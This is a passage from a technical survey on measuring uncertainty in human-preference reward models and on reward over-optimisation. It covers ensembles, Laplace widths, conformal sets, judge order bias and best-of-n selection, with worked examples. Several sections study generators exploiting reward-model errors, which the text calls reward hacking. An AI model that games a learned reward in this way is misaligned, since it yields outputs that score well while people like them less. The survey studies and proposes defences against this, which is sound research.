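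The contrast and density example shows how dropout can miss a lack of data. The linear head had a weight of 1.48 for contrast and zero for density, since no training pair differed in density. With a dropout rate of 10%, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.99 for the pair that differs only in contrast. The standard deviation is the same for the pair that also differs in density, because dropping a feature with zero weight changes nothing. The Laplace method gave 0.50 for the first pair and 3.04 for the second. A deep network with dropout in many layers behaves less simply, but its spread still depends on the dropout rate the developer picks.

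The Laplace approximation for a linear head needs one square matrix. With 4,096 features, the matrix holds 16.8 million numbers and takes up about 67 megabytes. The uncertainty estimate responds to missing data, as the example shows. But its width in an untested direction comes from the developer's prior, and it doesn't account for features that the encoder discards.

Developers can also measure how far a candidate's features lie from those of the training examples, for instance by averaging the distance to the ten nearest. This requires storing the training features, which take about 8 gigabytes for a million images at two bytes per number. But distances between single candidates can mislead. Suppose every training pair compares either two sparse pages or two dense ones. A sparse page and a dense page will both have close neighbours in the training data, but no choice shows which of them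 people prefer. Measuring distance between the feature differences of pairs avoids this problem, and the Laplace width does roughly this. *RewardUQ* doesn't include a plain distance method in its comparison.

| Signal | Runs of the large network | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | One per candidate | None |
| 20 small heads | One per candidate | Training 20 heads |
| 8 adapters | Eight per candidate | Training 8 adapters |
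| Dropout before the final layer | One per candidate | 20 runs of the final layer |
| Laplace, linear head | One per candidate | One matrix |
| Feature distance | One per candidate | Stored training features |
| Swapping the candidates | Two per pair, for models that take both at once | None |

### Ensembles that share a pretrained model

An early test of ensemble disagreement gave discouraging results. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained an ensemble on human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They started each member as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new, random final layer, then trained its entire network on a random half of the choices.

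The first experiment used disagreement to decide which comparisons to label. A program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human choice for the one on which the members disagreed most, until it had 4,096 choices. Training on these gave no better accuracy than training on the choices for 4,096 random comparisons. Selecting the comparisons with probabilities closest to one half didn't help either. The models' probabilities were well calibrated overall, so good calibration doesn't guarantee that probabilities will help identify missing data.

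Gleave and Irving couldn't know the correct probability for a pair from real votes, so they made artificial votes with known probabilities. They trained a model on all the human choices, treated its probabilities as correct and drew the votes from them. They then trained ensembles on a subset of these votes and compared the members' disagreement on each pair with the actual error. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42.

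That correlation is weak, but not as bad as it looks. Even a perfect measure of uncertainty can't predict individual errors, because an uncertain prediction may happen to be close. Suppose a method gives exactly the right standard deviation for every pair, errors are normally distributed, and two-thirds of the standard deviations lie within a factor of 1.65 of the typical one. The rank correlation between the standard deviation and the size of the error would still be only about 0.45. The failure to choose useful comparisons is therefore more worrying, although Gleave and Irving acknowledge that random selection may be hard to beat on a narrow task like summarisation.

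Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because all of them came from one pretrained model. Christiano and colleagues had trained their networks from scratch, and choosing pairs by disagreement had helped in about three-quarters of their tasks, by Gleave and Irving's count. The explanation is plausible, but Gleave and Irving didn't test it with an ensemble built from several pretrained models, which they recommended for future work.

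The methods in *RewardUQ* are designed to create variety with less compute, using adapters or small heads that a penalty keeps near their different random starting values. For some base models, however, the best penalty setting was zero, so only the random starting values made the heads differ. Every ensemble in *RewardUQ* uses a single pretrained model, so the comparison doesn't show whether using several would work better.

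### Four methods compared on text

*RewardUQ* compares ensembles of 20 small heads, ensembles of eight adapters, dropout with 20 patterns, and the Laplace approximation for a linear head. The researchers trained each method on three sets of text preferences: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000). They started from general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Adapters and dropout required more computation, so the researchers tested them only up to 4 billion parameters. The final test was RewardBench, a benchmark of text pairs covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

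The dropout method in *RewardUQ* can't be applied directly to images. It scores a text by how much more probable the text is under the fine-tuned language model than under the original. A model that takes a screenshot and returns a score doesn't compute these probabilities for the screenshot, so a developer would have to apply dropout to the scoring head instead.

Each method gives every text a score and an uncertainty, which *RewardUQ* turns into an interval around the score. It counts a prediction as confident if the two texts' intervals don't overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all test pairs on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. If the 600 kept pairs in the earlier example are the confident ones, these rates are 48% and 12%.

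The ranking score combines the two rates with the model's accuracy, a:

$$RS = \frac{\text{confident-true rate}}{a + 0.2(1-a)} - \frac{\text{confident-false rate}}{(1-a) + 0.2a}$$

The researchers chose the factor of 0.2. With a factor of zero, the score would only compare how often the model is confident when right with how often it is confident when wrong, whatever its accuracy. With a factor of one, the score would be the confident-true rate minus the confident-false rate. The next table shows the scores of four hypothetical models with the factor set to 0.2.

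| Model | Accuracy | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 400 pairs with the useful signal | 70% | 48% | 12% | 0.36 |
| Flags 400 pairs at random | 70% | 42% | 18% | 0.14 |
| Flags nothing | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0.24 |
| Flags nothing, but is more accurate | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0.40 |

When two models are equally accurate, the one with a useful uncertainty estimate gets a clearly better ranking score. But a model with 80% accuracy and no uncertainty estimate scores better than one with 70% accuracy and a useful estimate. The ranking score therefore suits someone who wants one number for a complete system, but it can't by itself show which method measures uncertainty best.

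The Laplace approximation had the highest ranking score in most settings, but small heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered most. Small heads and the Laplace method, which leave the encoder unchanged, did much better when they started from the Skywork models. They did worse than adapters and dropout when they started from the general Qwen3 models. This makes sense because an encoder never trained on preferences may not represent what people care about.

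Skywork's advantage comes partly from higher accuracy, which raises the ranking score. A model trained on 26 million pairs also has fewer gaps in its training, so it should guess less often, however well it detects its guesses. For designs, the result suggests starting from a model already trained on choices between images instead of a general encoder. That is a reasonable default, but *RewardUQ* didn't test it.

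The ranking score rose less and less as models grew, which the paper attributes to larger models being more overconfident. As size increased, the confident-true rate rose faster than the confident-false rate fell. This fits the explanation, although the smaller models, which gave more probabilities near one half, were also slightly overconfident when their probabilities were further from it. For models above 4 billion parameters, the evidence comes only from small heads and the Laplace method.

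All four methods were reasonably well calibrated, with expected calibration errors typically below 0.10. *RewardUQ* also measures an error for the bounds on each probability. It adds up the amounts by which lower bounds exceed the observed frequencies and ignores lower bounds that are too low, so an interval from 0 to 1 on every pair would have no error. The ranking score partly corrects for this, since a model with such wide intervals would never be confident and would score zero. The bound errors here were typically below 0.04, but a small bound error alone is little evidence that the intervals are informative.

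The comparison is further complicated by the multiplier that turns an uncertainty into an interval, which was 2 for small heads and dropout but 0.5 for the Laplace method. Halving the multiplier makes more predictions count as confident without changing which ones the method treats as most uncertain. Keeping the same number of predictions for every method would have removed this effect.

The experiments used text, and AI models, not people, supplied the preference labels in at least two of the three training sets, UltraFeedback and the Tulu 3 mixture. The researchers also used UltraFeedback to choose the settings for every method. An AI labeller may be more consistent than a group of designers, and its mistakes may follow different patterns. The four methods could easily rank differently on screenshots with human votes.

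### Tests on images

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training*, ran a keep-or-flag test on images. Many image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. Their model scores the unfinished image in the generator's internal format and outputs a mean and a variance, much as HPSv3 does. It was right on 79.4% of 2,000 pairs. When they kept the half with the lowest variance, accuracy rose to 90.1%, which implies 68.7% on the other half. The AUROC was 0.69.

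This separation is larger than many signals would achieve, but the researchers point out that the 2,000 pairs were in the training data. The test therefore shows that the variance was higher for training choices the model failed to fit, not whether it rises on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. The paper's main table of diagnostics also leaves out the score gap, which might have separated the pairs just as well.

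Li and colleagues also found that the variance averaged 0.24 on the pairs where people were least confident in their choices and 0.07 on those where they were most confident. This supports the view that a learned variance mainly measures how contested a pair is. A developer could use it to avoid training a generator on contested preferences, but it would be a poor way to look for missing data.

The size of the variance also depends on penalties the developer chooses, one of which discourages the model from raising the variance instead of correcting its scores. When Li and colleagues trained on the preference loss alone, average accuracy on four image benchmarks was 52.0%, close to chance. Training with every penalty except the one on variance gave 68.7%, and training with all of them gave 73.5%.

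Some developers use an uncertainty signal without this kind of check. *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (2025) trains an ensemble to predict the reward for a prompt and an image-generation pipeline, with each member trained on a different part of the data. If the members disagree by more than a set amount, the reward is set to zero. Penalizing disagreement is sensible, but zero is a penalty only if ordinary rewards are positive. Bradley–Terry training doesn't ensure this, because it leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary.

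### Swapping the two candidates

A model that scores each candidate separately will make the same choice regardless of their order. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) calls such models pointwise. A model that takes both candidates at once, such as a prompted judge, may change its choice when their order changes. Zhang and colleagues' network for driving videos prevents this by combining both orders. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders also prevents it.

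If a judge picks whichever page is shown first in both orders, it chooses each page once and is right in exactly one order. Its average accuracy on such pairs is therefore 50%, so reversals identify predictions that are no better than chance.

Even trained models can often change their choice when the two outputs are swapped. *AesRM* (2026) describes models that compare the aesthetics of two videos. On its own benchmark, swapping the videos changed the choice on 16% of pairs for the version that answers directly and on 21% for the version that reasons in writing first. The paper's text gives both rates as below 20%, but its table contradicts this. UniRM, a general model, changed its choice on 30% of pairs. On GenAI-Bench, all three models changed their choice on 10 to 11% of pairs.

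Removing these pairs still leaves many errors, because a judge can make the same mistake in both orders. The direct version of AesRM was right on 68.9% of the pairs in its own benchmark. If its accuracy is about the same in both orders, it was right on about 73% of the pairs where its choice stayed the same, which means more than a quarter of its consistent choices were wrong.

Some ways of summarising the effect of order can hide a judge's preference for one position. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) subtracts accuracy with all the images swapped from accuracy in the original order. If the preferred image comes first in half the pairs, a judge that always picks the first image gets 50% both times, so the difference is zero. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), a test of judges for speech recordings, instead compares accuracy when the correct recording comes first with accuracy when it comes second.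 One judge did 29.4 points better, on average, when the correct recording came second, so its choice of recording must have changed with the order on at least 29.4% of pairs. *ParaPairAudioBench* also counts the changed choices directly, which catches random changes as well as a preference for one position.

In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) tested what happens when a developer keeps only the choices that stay the same when the images are reordered. For 300 prompts about everyday life in ten countries, a prompted judge with 4 billion parameters picked the best of three or four images, once in each of three orders. It chose the first image in 49% of calls, compared with 28% expected by chance, and changed its choice on 60% of prompts. Seo then compared the chosen images with human ratings from 0 to 1 that the judge had never seen.

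| Choices by the 4-billion-parameter judge | Prompts | Rating compared with a random pick |
|---|---|---|
| All, in the original order | 300 | +0.039 |
| Same image chosen in all three orders | 121 | +0.141 |
| Choice changed with the order | 179 | −0.030 |

The check worked very well for this judge. Image ratings varied slightly more on the kept prompts than on the rejected ones, so the kept prompts were not simply easier. Taking a majority vote over the three orders, without rejecting any prompts, raised the gain across all 300 prompts from 0.039 to 0.065.

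When the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with a weaker one, though, its choices were 0.060 worse than random picks. Both judges tended to choose early images, so they often agreed for reasons unrelated to the images' content. Agreement within an ensemble can be similarly misleading when all its members share a flaw from the same pretrained model.

The check also stopped being useful with a better judge. A version with 8 billion parameters showed almost no preference for a position, and the same rule mostly discarded good choices. Seo added this comparison after seeing the main results and labels it exploratory. But the result makes sense, since a check for order effects can't help much when a model has almost none, and it is a good reason to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

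Li and colleagues, *AesRM* and Seo worked with images and video. None of them tested interface designs or compared ensembles, Laplace widths and feature distance on the same images. The comparison in *RewardUQ* is a starting point for those signals, but developers will have to run their own keep-or-flag tests on rendered pages.

### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Distribution-informed Efficient Conformal Prediction for Full Ranking* (2026) sets out the general method. The developer needs labelled pairs that the model hasn't trained on and a measure of how strange each possible outcome looks. For a choice between two pages, this measure can be one minus the model's probability for that outcome.

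Suppose 90% of the actual choices in these calibration pairs had a strangeness of at most 0.70. For a new pair, the set then contains every outcome the model gives a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives page A a probability of 0.95, the set contains only A. If it gives A a probability of 0.60, the set contains both A and B, which in effect flags the pair.

The 90% guarantee applies to all the sets together, so the definite answers can be right less often than that. If 600 of 1,000 sets contain both pages, those 600 can't be wrong. The 100 errors that the guarantee allows can then all fall among the other 400, and the definite answers may be right only 75% of the time.

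The guarantee also requires the calibration pairs and the new pairs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all of them are random draws from the same source. It no longer applies if users start asking mainly for Arabic pages. Coverage is an average over all pairs, so if ten pairs in a thousand were Arabic, all ten could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. With this measure of strangeness, the method flags every pair with a score gap below 0.85, so it keeps the same confident guesses as any other rule based on the gap.

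*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) extends the method from outcomes to the score gap. It finds all the gaps that would make the outcomes in the conformal set likely enough. For two candidates under the Bradley–Terry model, a set with both outcomes rules out no gaps, and a set with only A rules out only the gaps up to some cut-off. The method can therefore show that people probably prefer A, but not by how much. Its guarantee assumes that the preference model has the correct mathematical form and that the votes are independent once the pairs are known.

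### Asking people again about the flagged pairs

The developer in the keep-or-flag example has flagged 400 pairs, of which the model got 180 wrong. Collecting new votes on the flagged pairs can show why. Nine votes per pair would make 3,600 votes, or about nine hours of work at the pace of the designers in DesignPref. The chance that at least eight of the nine votes agree is only 4% if people are evenly split on a pair, but 77% if the true split is 90–10.

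Suppose people agree almost completely on 150 of the flagged pairs and are evenly split on the other 250. On the split pairs, any model would get about 125 right and 125 wrong. Since the model got 220 right in total, it must have got about 95 of the other 150 right, or 63%. About 125 of its 180 errors were therefore unavoidable, and the other 55 were on pairs where people saw a clear difference. The developer should collect more choices on pairs like those 150, and the model should give the 250 split pairs probabilities near one half.

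Strong agreement among voters shows that the model lacked knowledge, but more votes won't always supply it. For example, a model that receives only screenshots can't detect that a button doesn't work. To check whether more votes help, the developer can add people's choices on similar pairs to the training data, retrain the model and see whether its accuracy improves on new pairs of that kind.

*Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides 365 test pairs in which the correct choice depends little on taste. In each pair, one image matches a description of where objects should be and the other breaks part of it, and people checked the labels. HPSv3, the image preference model by Ma and colleagues, picked the correct image in only 65.2% of pairs. Tang and colleagues' own model, which gives each image a mean and a standard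 deviation as HPSv3 does, reached 95.8%. These accuracy figures don't depend on the standard deviations, so a natural next test would be whether HPSv3's standard deviation, or the disagreement in an ensemble, is higher on the pairs that HPSv3 gets wrong. Differences in taste could explain few of those errors, though in some HPSv3 might have picked a prettier image that ignores the description.

The developer should also collect fresh votes on a random sample of the 600 kept pairs. The model got 120 of the 600 wrong, but in many of these cases the single recorded vote may have come from someone in the minority. If all nine new voters reject a page to which the model gave a probability of 0.95, the signal failed to flag a confident guess.

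## Experiments with unfamiliar and optimised outputs

Outputs can differ from a preference model's training data for two separate reasons. Users may switch to a new image generator or ask for pages in a style that no annotator judged. The developer may also generate many candidates and keep the one the model scores highest. This selection tends to favour outputs that the model overrates, even when every candidate comes from a familiar generator, whereas a new generator has no particular tendency to produce such outputs.

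### New generators

Ma and colleagues built HPDv3 partly because older preference datasets lacked images from newer generators. Models trained on those older datasets do much worse on HPDv3. ImageReward and PickScore, neither of which was trained on HPDv2 or HPDv3, were 14 to 15 points less accurate on HPDv3 than on HPDv2.

Some of the drop may only reflect that HPDv2's pairs are easier. But HPSv3's architecture scored about ten points higher on HPDv3 when trained on the full mixture than when trained on any single older dataset. So people's choices on the new pairs were fairly predictable, but the older datasets didn't contain enough information to predict them.

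HPSv3 may be ageing in turn, which would help to explain its low accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2.

### A test on South-East Asian images

*Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues, 2026) compared four image preference models with human ratings on 500 pairs, to find one that could pick good training images of South-East Asian culture. The last column of the table, calculated from these results, shows how many pairs would have to have tied scores for each model to have been right on half of the rest.

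| Model | Scored the higher-rated image higher | Ties needed for 50% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| VisionReward | 46.6% | 7% |
| UnifiedReward | 44.2% | 12% |
| ImageReward | 39.4% | 21% |
| HPSv2 | 38.4% | 23% |

Random scores without ties would give 50%, with a standard error of about 2.2 points. VisionReward's result is therefore compatible with chance, while ImageReward and HPSv2 score clearly below it. The way the researchers built the test makes it doubtful that these models' preferences are the opposite of South-East Asian taste.

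The ratings come from *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (2025), an earlier project to collect images from the region. Three annotators, one each for food, landmarks and traditions, rated 250 images apiece, including real photographs and images from four generators. They scored each image from one to three on how well it matched its description and on how natural it looked. Cahyawijaya and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, averaged them for each image, and drew random pairs of images with different averages. They counted a tie between a model's scores as a miss, which matters most for models that rate images on a coarse scale. ImageReward and HPSv2 output finely graded numbers, so ties are unlikely to explain their results.

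The researchers also don't describe matching the pairs by prompt, so a pair might contain a plate of noodles and a temple. Choices between images for the same prompt don't determine which of those should score higher. If the pairs were spread evenly over the three topics, about two-thirds would compare ratings by different annotators, and one annotator may have been stricter than another. Both problems add noise, which pulls a model's result towards 50%.

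The photographs might explain the results below 50%, which noise does not. In the original project, photographs received nearly perfect ratings, while no generator averaged even 1.5 out of 3 for matching the description. If photographs made up a fifth of the images, about a third of randomly drawn pairs would contain exactly one photograph, and the share would be higher after removing ties. Some of the photographs were amateur snapshots, and a model trained mainly on choices between generated images could easily score a glossy, inaccurate picture above a plain photograph of the right dish. This failure would matter to someone filtering a mixed collection, but it wouldn't be specific to South-East Asia.

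The test also had no comparison group, so the same procedure might have given similar figures for French food and German landmarks. It therefore shows that these scores are unsafe for ranking a mixed set of images from the region, but it doesn't show how well the models predict local people's choices between two images for one prompt. Measuring that would require several local votes on each pair, half credit for ties, and a matching set of pairs from a region that the training data cover well. Cahyawijaya and colleagues chose UnifiedReward as their filter despite its 44.2%, because it could process large numbers of images quickly.

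### How selection finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a generator makes several login pages that people would like equally well. The model's scores should all be the same, but each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring page is the one with the largest positive error. On average, this error is 1.0 with 4 candidates, 1.8 with 16, 2.1 with 32 and 2.8 with 256. With 32 candidates, the Bradley–Terry formula would give a probability of about 0.89 that a person prefers the winner to a typical page, although people would split evenly.

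The average error over all candidates is still zero, so an unbiased model gives biased scores to the candidates it selects.

Real candidates differ in quality, so selection usually helps. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the errors, the highest-scoring of 32 pages averages 2.9, and half of that comes from true quality. With bell-shaped errors like these, adding candidates always helps, but true quality rises less than the score.

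Quality can fall if a few candidates have a flaw that the model rewards. For example, one page in 100 might have small text over a dramatic photograph. People find it hard to read, so its true quality is −3, but the model scores it at 8. The other pages are as before.

| Candidates | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
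| 8 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 32 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| 256 | 7.7 | −2.6 |

A set of 8 candidates usually contains no flawed page, so selection picks a good one. A set of 256 has a 92% chance of containing at least one flawed page, and selection then picks a flawed page. This is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after true quality has started to fall. A held-out test would hardly reveal the problem, since only 2% of random pairs contain a flawed page. Even if the model got all of those pairs wrong, its accuracy would drop by at most two points.

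Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) show something similar with real images in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*. They generated up to 256 images per prompt and kept the one that a given model scored highest. When they scored with BLIP-2, a general image–text model, the chosen images got worse as the pool grew from 16 to 256. ImageReward sometimes chose images in which the requested object was only partly visible. These are selected examples, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

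### Experiments with a model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation directly takes many human judgements, because people have to judge the winning outputs at every level of selection. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large text reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of texts labelled by the large one. They then selected texts, or trained a language model to write texts, that scored highly with a small model, and checked the results with the large one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

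They measured the strength of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the outputs follow the generator's original distribution and grows as they move away from it. For picking the best of n candidates, it is

$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 0.6 for 4 candidates, 2.5 for 32 and 4.5 for 256. With d as the square root of this number, the gain in the large model's score closely followed

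$$\text{gain} = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α describes how quickly selection helps at first and β how quickly the mistakes catch up. The gain is largest at d = α/2β. Small models with more parameters or more training labels led to better results before the decline.

The curve shows disagreement between two models. A text that exploits a weakness in both counts as an improvement, so this kind of experiment can miss some failures that people would notice.

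Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a similar set-up in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models and scored each text conservatively, either by taking the lowest of the five scores or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. When they picked the best of many texts, conservative scoring almost eliminated over-optimisation and improved the final result by up to 70%. When they trained the text generator with reinforcement learning, conservative scoring reduced over-optimisation, and combining it with a small KL penalty prevented over-optimisation. The benefits held even when they reversed a quarter of the labels.

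These results are encouraging, but the experiment favoured ensembles. Apart from the deliberate noise, the labels were correct by definition, because the stand-in was also the final judge. Human annotators might consistently choose saturated colours at first glance and regret it later, and all five models would then learn the same mistake.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found shared mistakes of this kind among text reward models. The models had similar accuracy and mostly agreed on familiar data, but disagreed on text from a generator trained to score highly. They disagreed more when they had been pretrained with different random seeds than when they differed only in the seed for the final training on preferences. Ensembles of models with different pretraining seeds also worked better, but generators still exploited them. In a task about helpful answers,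 for example, training pushed the generator towards writing lists, which every model in the ensemble rewarded.

Averaging has this limit because it doesn't reduce the error that all members share. If each member's error is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, each with a variance of 0.5, a single member's error has a standard deviation of 1. When that member scores 32 equally good pages, the expected error on the highest-scoring page is 2.1. Averaging five members reduces the variance of the individual part to 0.1 but leaves the shared part at 0.5. The expected error on the highest-scoring page falls to 1.6, of which 1.3 is shared. With infinitely many members, the expected error would still be about 1.5.

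Penalising disagreement between an ensemble's members doesn't remove the errors they share, because the members don't disagree about them. As the ensemble removes more of the individual errors, these shared errors make up a larger proportion of those that remain. Models built on different encoders and trained on choices from different groups of people should share fewer errors, though for interface designs this is still only a reasonable guess.

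### Penalties from a single model

Running several large models takes a lot of computation, so researchers have also tried penalties based on one model's own uncertainty. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) applied the Laplace approximation to the small LoRA adapters of a text reward model. They lowered each score by a penalty based on the resulting standard deviation or variance, and found that this reduced over-optimisation when they picked the best of many texts. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) calculated uncertainty without an ensemble, from the inputs to the model's final layer. They used it while training a text generator on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, and also reported less over-optimisation.

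The earlier example with contrast and density shows the effect of such a penalty. Suppose two candidate pages both lead a reference page by 2.97 points. The first differs from the reference only in contrast, and its lead has a standard deviation of 0.50. The second also differs in the untested density, and its lead has a standard deviation of 3.04. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 2.47 for the first page and −0.07 for the second. The developer would therefore choose the first page, because people's choices support its lead.

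However, how well the penalty works depends on the prior. With the stricter prior from that example, subtracting one standard deviation would leave the second page at 2.39, almost level with the first. Choosing among hundreds of pages would turn up density differences that this weak penalty barely affects.

Newer work hasn't settled how well these penalties would work on images. *RewardUQ* compares the uncertainty estimates on text. Li and colleagues trained an image preference model that learns a variance, but they checked the variance against errors on pairs from the training set. Neither check shows whether uncertainty is high for an image that won because the preference model scored it too high. A direct test would select the best image from sets of 4, 32 and 256, with and without the penalty, and ask people to compare the winners.

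### Comparing one image's scores for several prompts

Kim and colleagues ran a test of this kind with people, using their TextNorm method, which estimates confidence by changing the prompt instead of the model. If an image scores equally high for "a deer and an orange" and "a deer-like orange", the high score is weak evidence that the image matches the first prompt.

The method starts with a set of contrasting prompts that sound similar but mean something else. For simple prompts a rule is enough, such as changing "two dogs" to "three dogs". For more complicated ones, GPT-4 writes the alternatives after seeing examples of common mistakes by image generators. The preference model then scores the image for every prompt, and TextNorm calculates the original prompt's share:

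$$\text{share} = \frac{e^{r(x_0,y)/T}}{e^{r(x_0,y)/T} + \sum_j e^{r(x_j,y)/T}}$$

Here r is the model's score, y is the image, x₀ is the original prompt and each xⱼ is a contrasting prompt. The temperature T sets how strongly score differences affect the share.

Kim and colleagues report scores for two images made for the prompt "a deer and an orange". ImageReward gives the first image 1.75 for that prompt and between −0.03 and 1.45 for four alternatives. With a temperature of 1, the original prompt's share is 36%. The second image gets 0.38 for the original prompt but 1.10 for "a deer", and the original prompt's share is 20%, the same as if all five prompts had equal scores. PickScore, however, scores the first image slightly higher for "a deer and two oranges" than for the original prompt. Because different models make different mistakes, the researchers average the shares from ImageReward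 and PickScore and, for some kinds of prompt, subtract a penalty when the two differ.

Their benchmark has 550 prompts with 50 images each. Three annotators marked whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority decided. The table shows the AUROC, here the probability that a matching image gets a higher score than a non-matching one for the same prompt.

| Prompts | ImageReward | PickScore | TextNorm |
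|---|---|---|---|
| Varied prompts | 0.761 | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Numbers of objects | 0.657 | 0.731 | 0.807 |
| Two different objects | 0.774 | 0.785 | 0.844 |

The largest gain is in counting, where the individual models are weakest. PickScore's published results for single prompts average about 0.87 when the prompt asks for two objects but only 0.59 when it asks for six, compared with 0.76 for TextNorm on six.

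It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the contrasting prompts. Over the whole benchmark, PickScore alone gets 0.764, and adding contrasting prompts written by the language model raises this to 0.780. Combining the result with ImageReward adds more, raising it to 0.822, but the researchers didn't report a version that combines the two models without contrasting prompts. Random prompts lowered the result to 0.641, so the contrasting prompts have to be well chosen.

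Annotators compared images without knowing their scores. On prompt match, images chosen with TextNorm from pools of 16, 64 or 256 won two to three times as often as they lost against those chosen with ImageReward and PickScore, with similar or slightly lower image quality. The researchers also used each score to train an image generator. With supervised training on the highest-scoring images, TextNorm won about twice as often as it lost on prompt match, at similar image quality. With reinforcement learning, which optimises harder, TextNorm's advantage on prompt match grew, but image quality got worse.

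Kim and colleagues tuned TextNorm on annotators' judgements that were mainly about prompt match, and they suspect this is why quality suffered. The formula may be another reason. Suppose an image's score is the sum of its general appeal and its match with the prompt. The appeal is the same for every prompt, so it appears in every term of the fraction and cancels out. For example, adding 3 to all five scores of the first deer image leaves its share at 36%. Real scores don't split exactly this way, but TextNorm still removes much of what a preference model has learned about which images people find attractive.

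TextNorm is therefore good for checking whether an image shows what someone asked for, but poor for judging taste. For a banking login page, the contrasting prompts might ask for a game's login page or a bank's account page. These would help detect a page of the wrong kind, but two suitable banking login pages could have the same share even if people strongly preferred one of them. The evaluation prompts also came from the benchmark used for tuning, so the results may be somewhat worse on new prompts.

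### Whether better scores would end exploitation

Researchers disagree about whether better reward models would prevent over-optimisation. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduced DRaFT, which trains an image generator by passing the gradient of the score back through the steps that produce the image. They interpreted exploitation as a sign of deficiencies in existing reward models, which makes improving the scores the natural remedy. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) argue that exploitation follows from maximising the expected score and would happen with any reward model.

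Their proof is short. For a given prompt, let p(x) be the probability that the generator makes image x, and r(x) the image's score. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_x p(x)\, r(x) \le \max_x r(x)$$

A generator's average score can't exceed the highest score any image gets, and it reaches that score only if the generator makes only images with the highest score. If there is just one such image, the ideal generator makes it every time. Randomly switching off parts of the reward model during training doesn't prevent this, because averaging over the random choices just gives another score with its own maximum.

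The argument is correct, but Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean that the generator loses its variety. This is different from over-optimisation in the sense of a score rising without a matching rise in human preference, which requires an error in the score. If the scores matched people's preferences perfectly, a generator that always made the top-scoring image would be monotonous, but people would not, on average, prefer any other image.

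Monotonous outputs can still do harm, especially where people disagree. Suppose 51% of people prefer a light login page and 49% a dark one. A perfectly accurate Bradley–Terry model would score the light page only 0.04 higher. Even with those accurate scores, unrestricted training to maximise them would remove every dark page.

The proof also assumes that the generator can produce any distribution of images and that training continues until it reaches the optimum. It assumes that only one image, or very few, has the highest score, because a generator can vary freely among images that tie. Finally, it assumes that each image is scored on its own, since a developer who scored sets of images could reward variety directly. Real generators don't meet the first two assumptions exactly, but Jena and colleagues found a severe loss of variety even when they trained only small adapters, so the result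 is relevant in practice.

Their experiments also contain evidence for the opposing view. Generators trained to get high PickScore or HPSv2 scores consistently matched their prompts less well than the original generators, as measured by CLIP. Some produced cartoon-like pictures even when the prompt asked for a photo. A preference model that accurately captured what people want from a photo prompt should have penalised those pictures.

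In a user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes comparing ordinary DRaFT with a gentler version, which uses the original generator for the early steps, which mostly settle the composition, and the trained generator for the later steps, which add detail. People preferred the gentler version's images for both variety and quality, and judged the two versions about equally faithful to the prompt. The preference for variety supports Jena and colleagues. The preference for quality fits the other view better, because ordinary DRaFT generally scored higher, whereas accurate scores would have favoured the images people liked. However, each vote compared sets of nine images, so repetition may also have lowered ordinary DRaFT's quality ratings.

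The usual way to preserve variety is to penalise the generator for moving away from its original distribution. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the ideal distribution is

$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{original}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\lambda}$$

The generator would then keep producing both the light and dark login pages. If they were equally common at first, a λ of 1 would leave them at 51% and 49%. But the penalty doesn't distinguish a real advantage from a mistake. Suppose 1% of a generator's images have a flaw that the model overrates by 5 points, and all the others score zero. With a λ of 1, the flawed images would make up 60% of the output.

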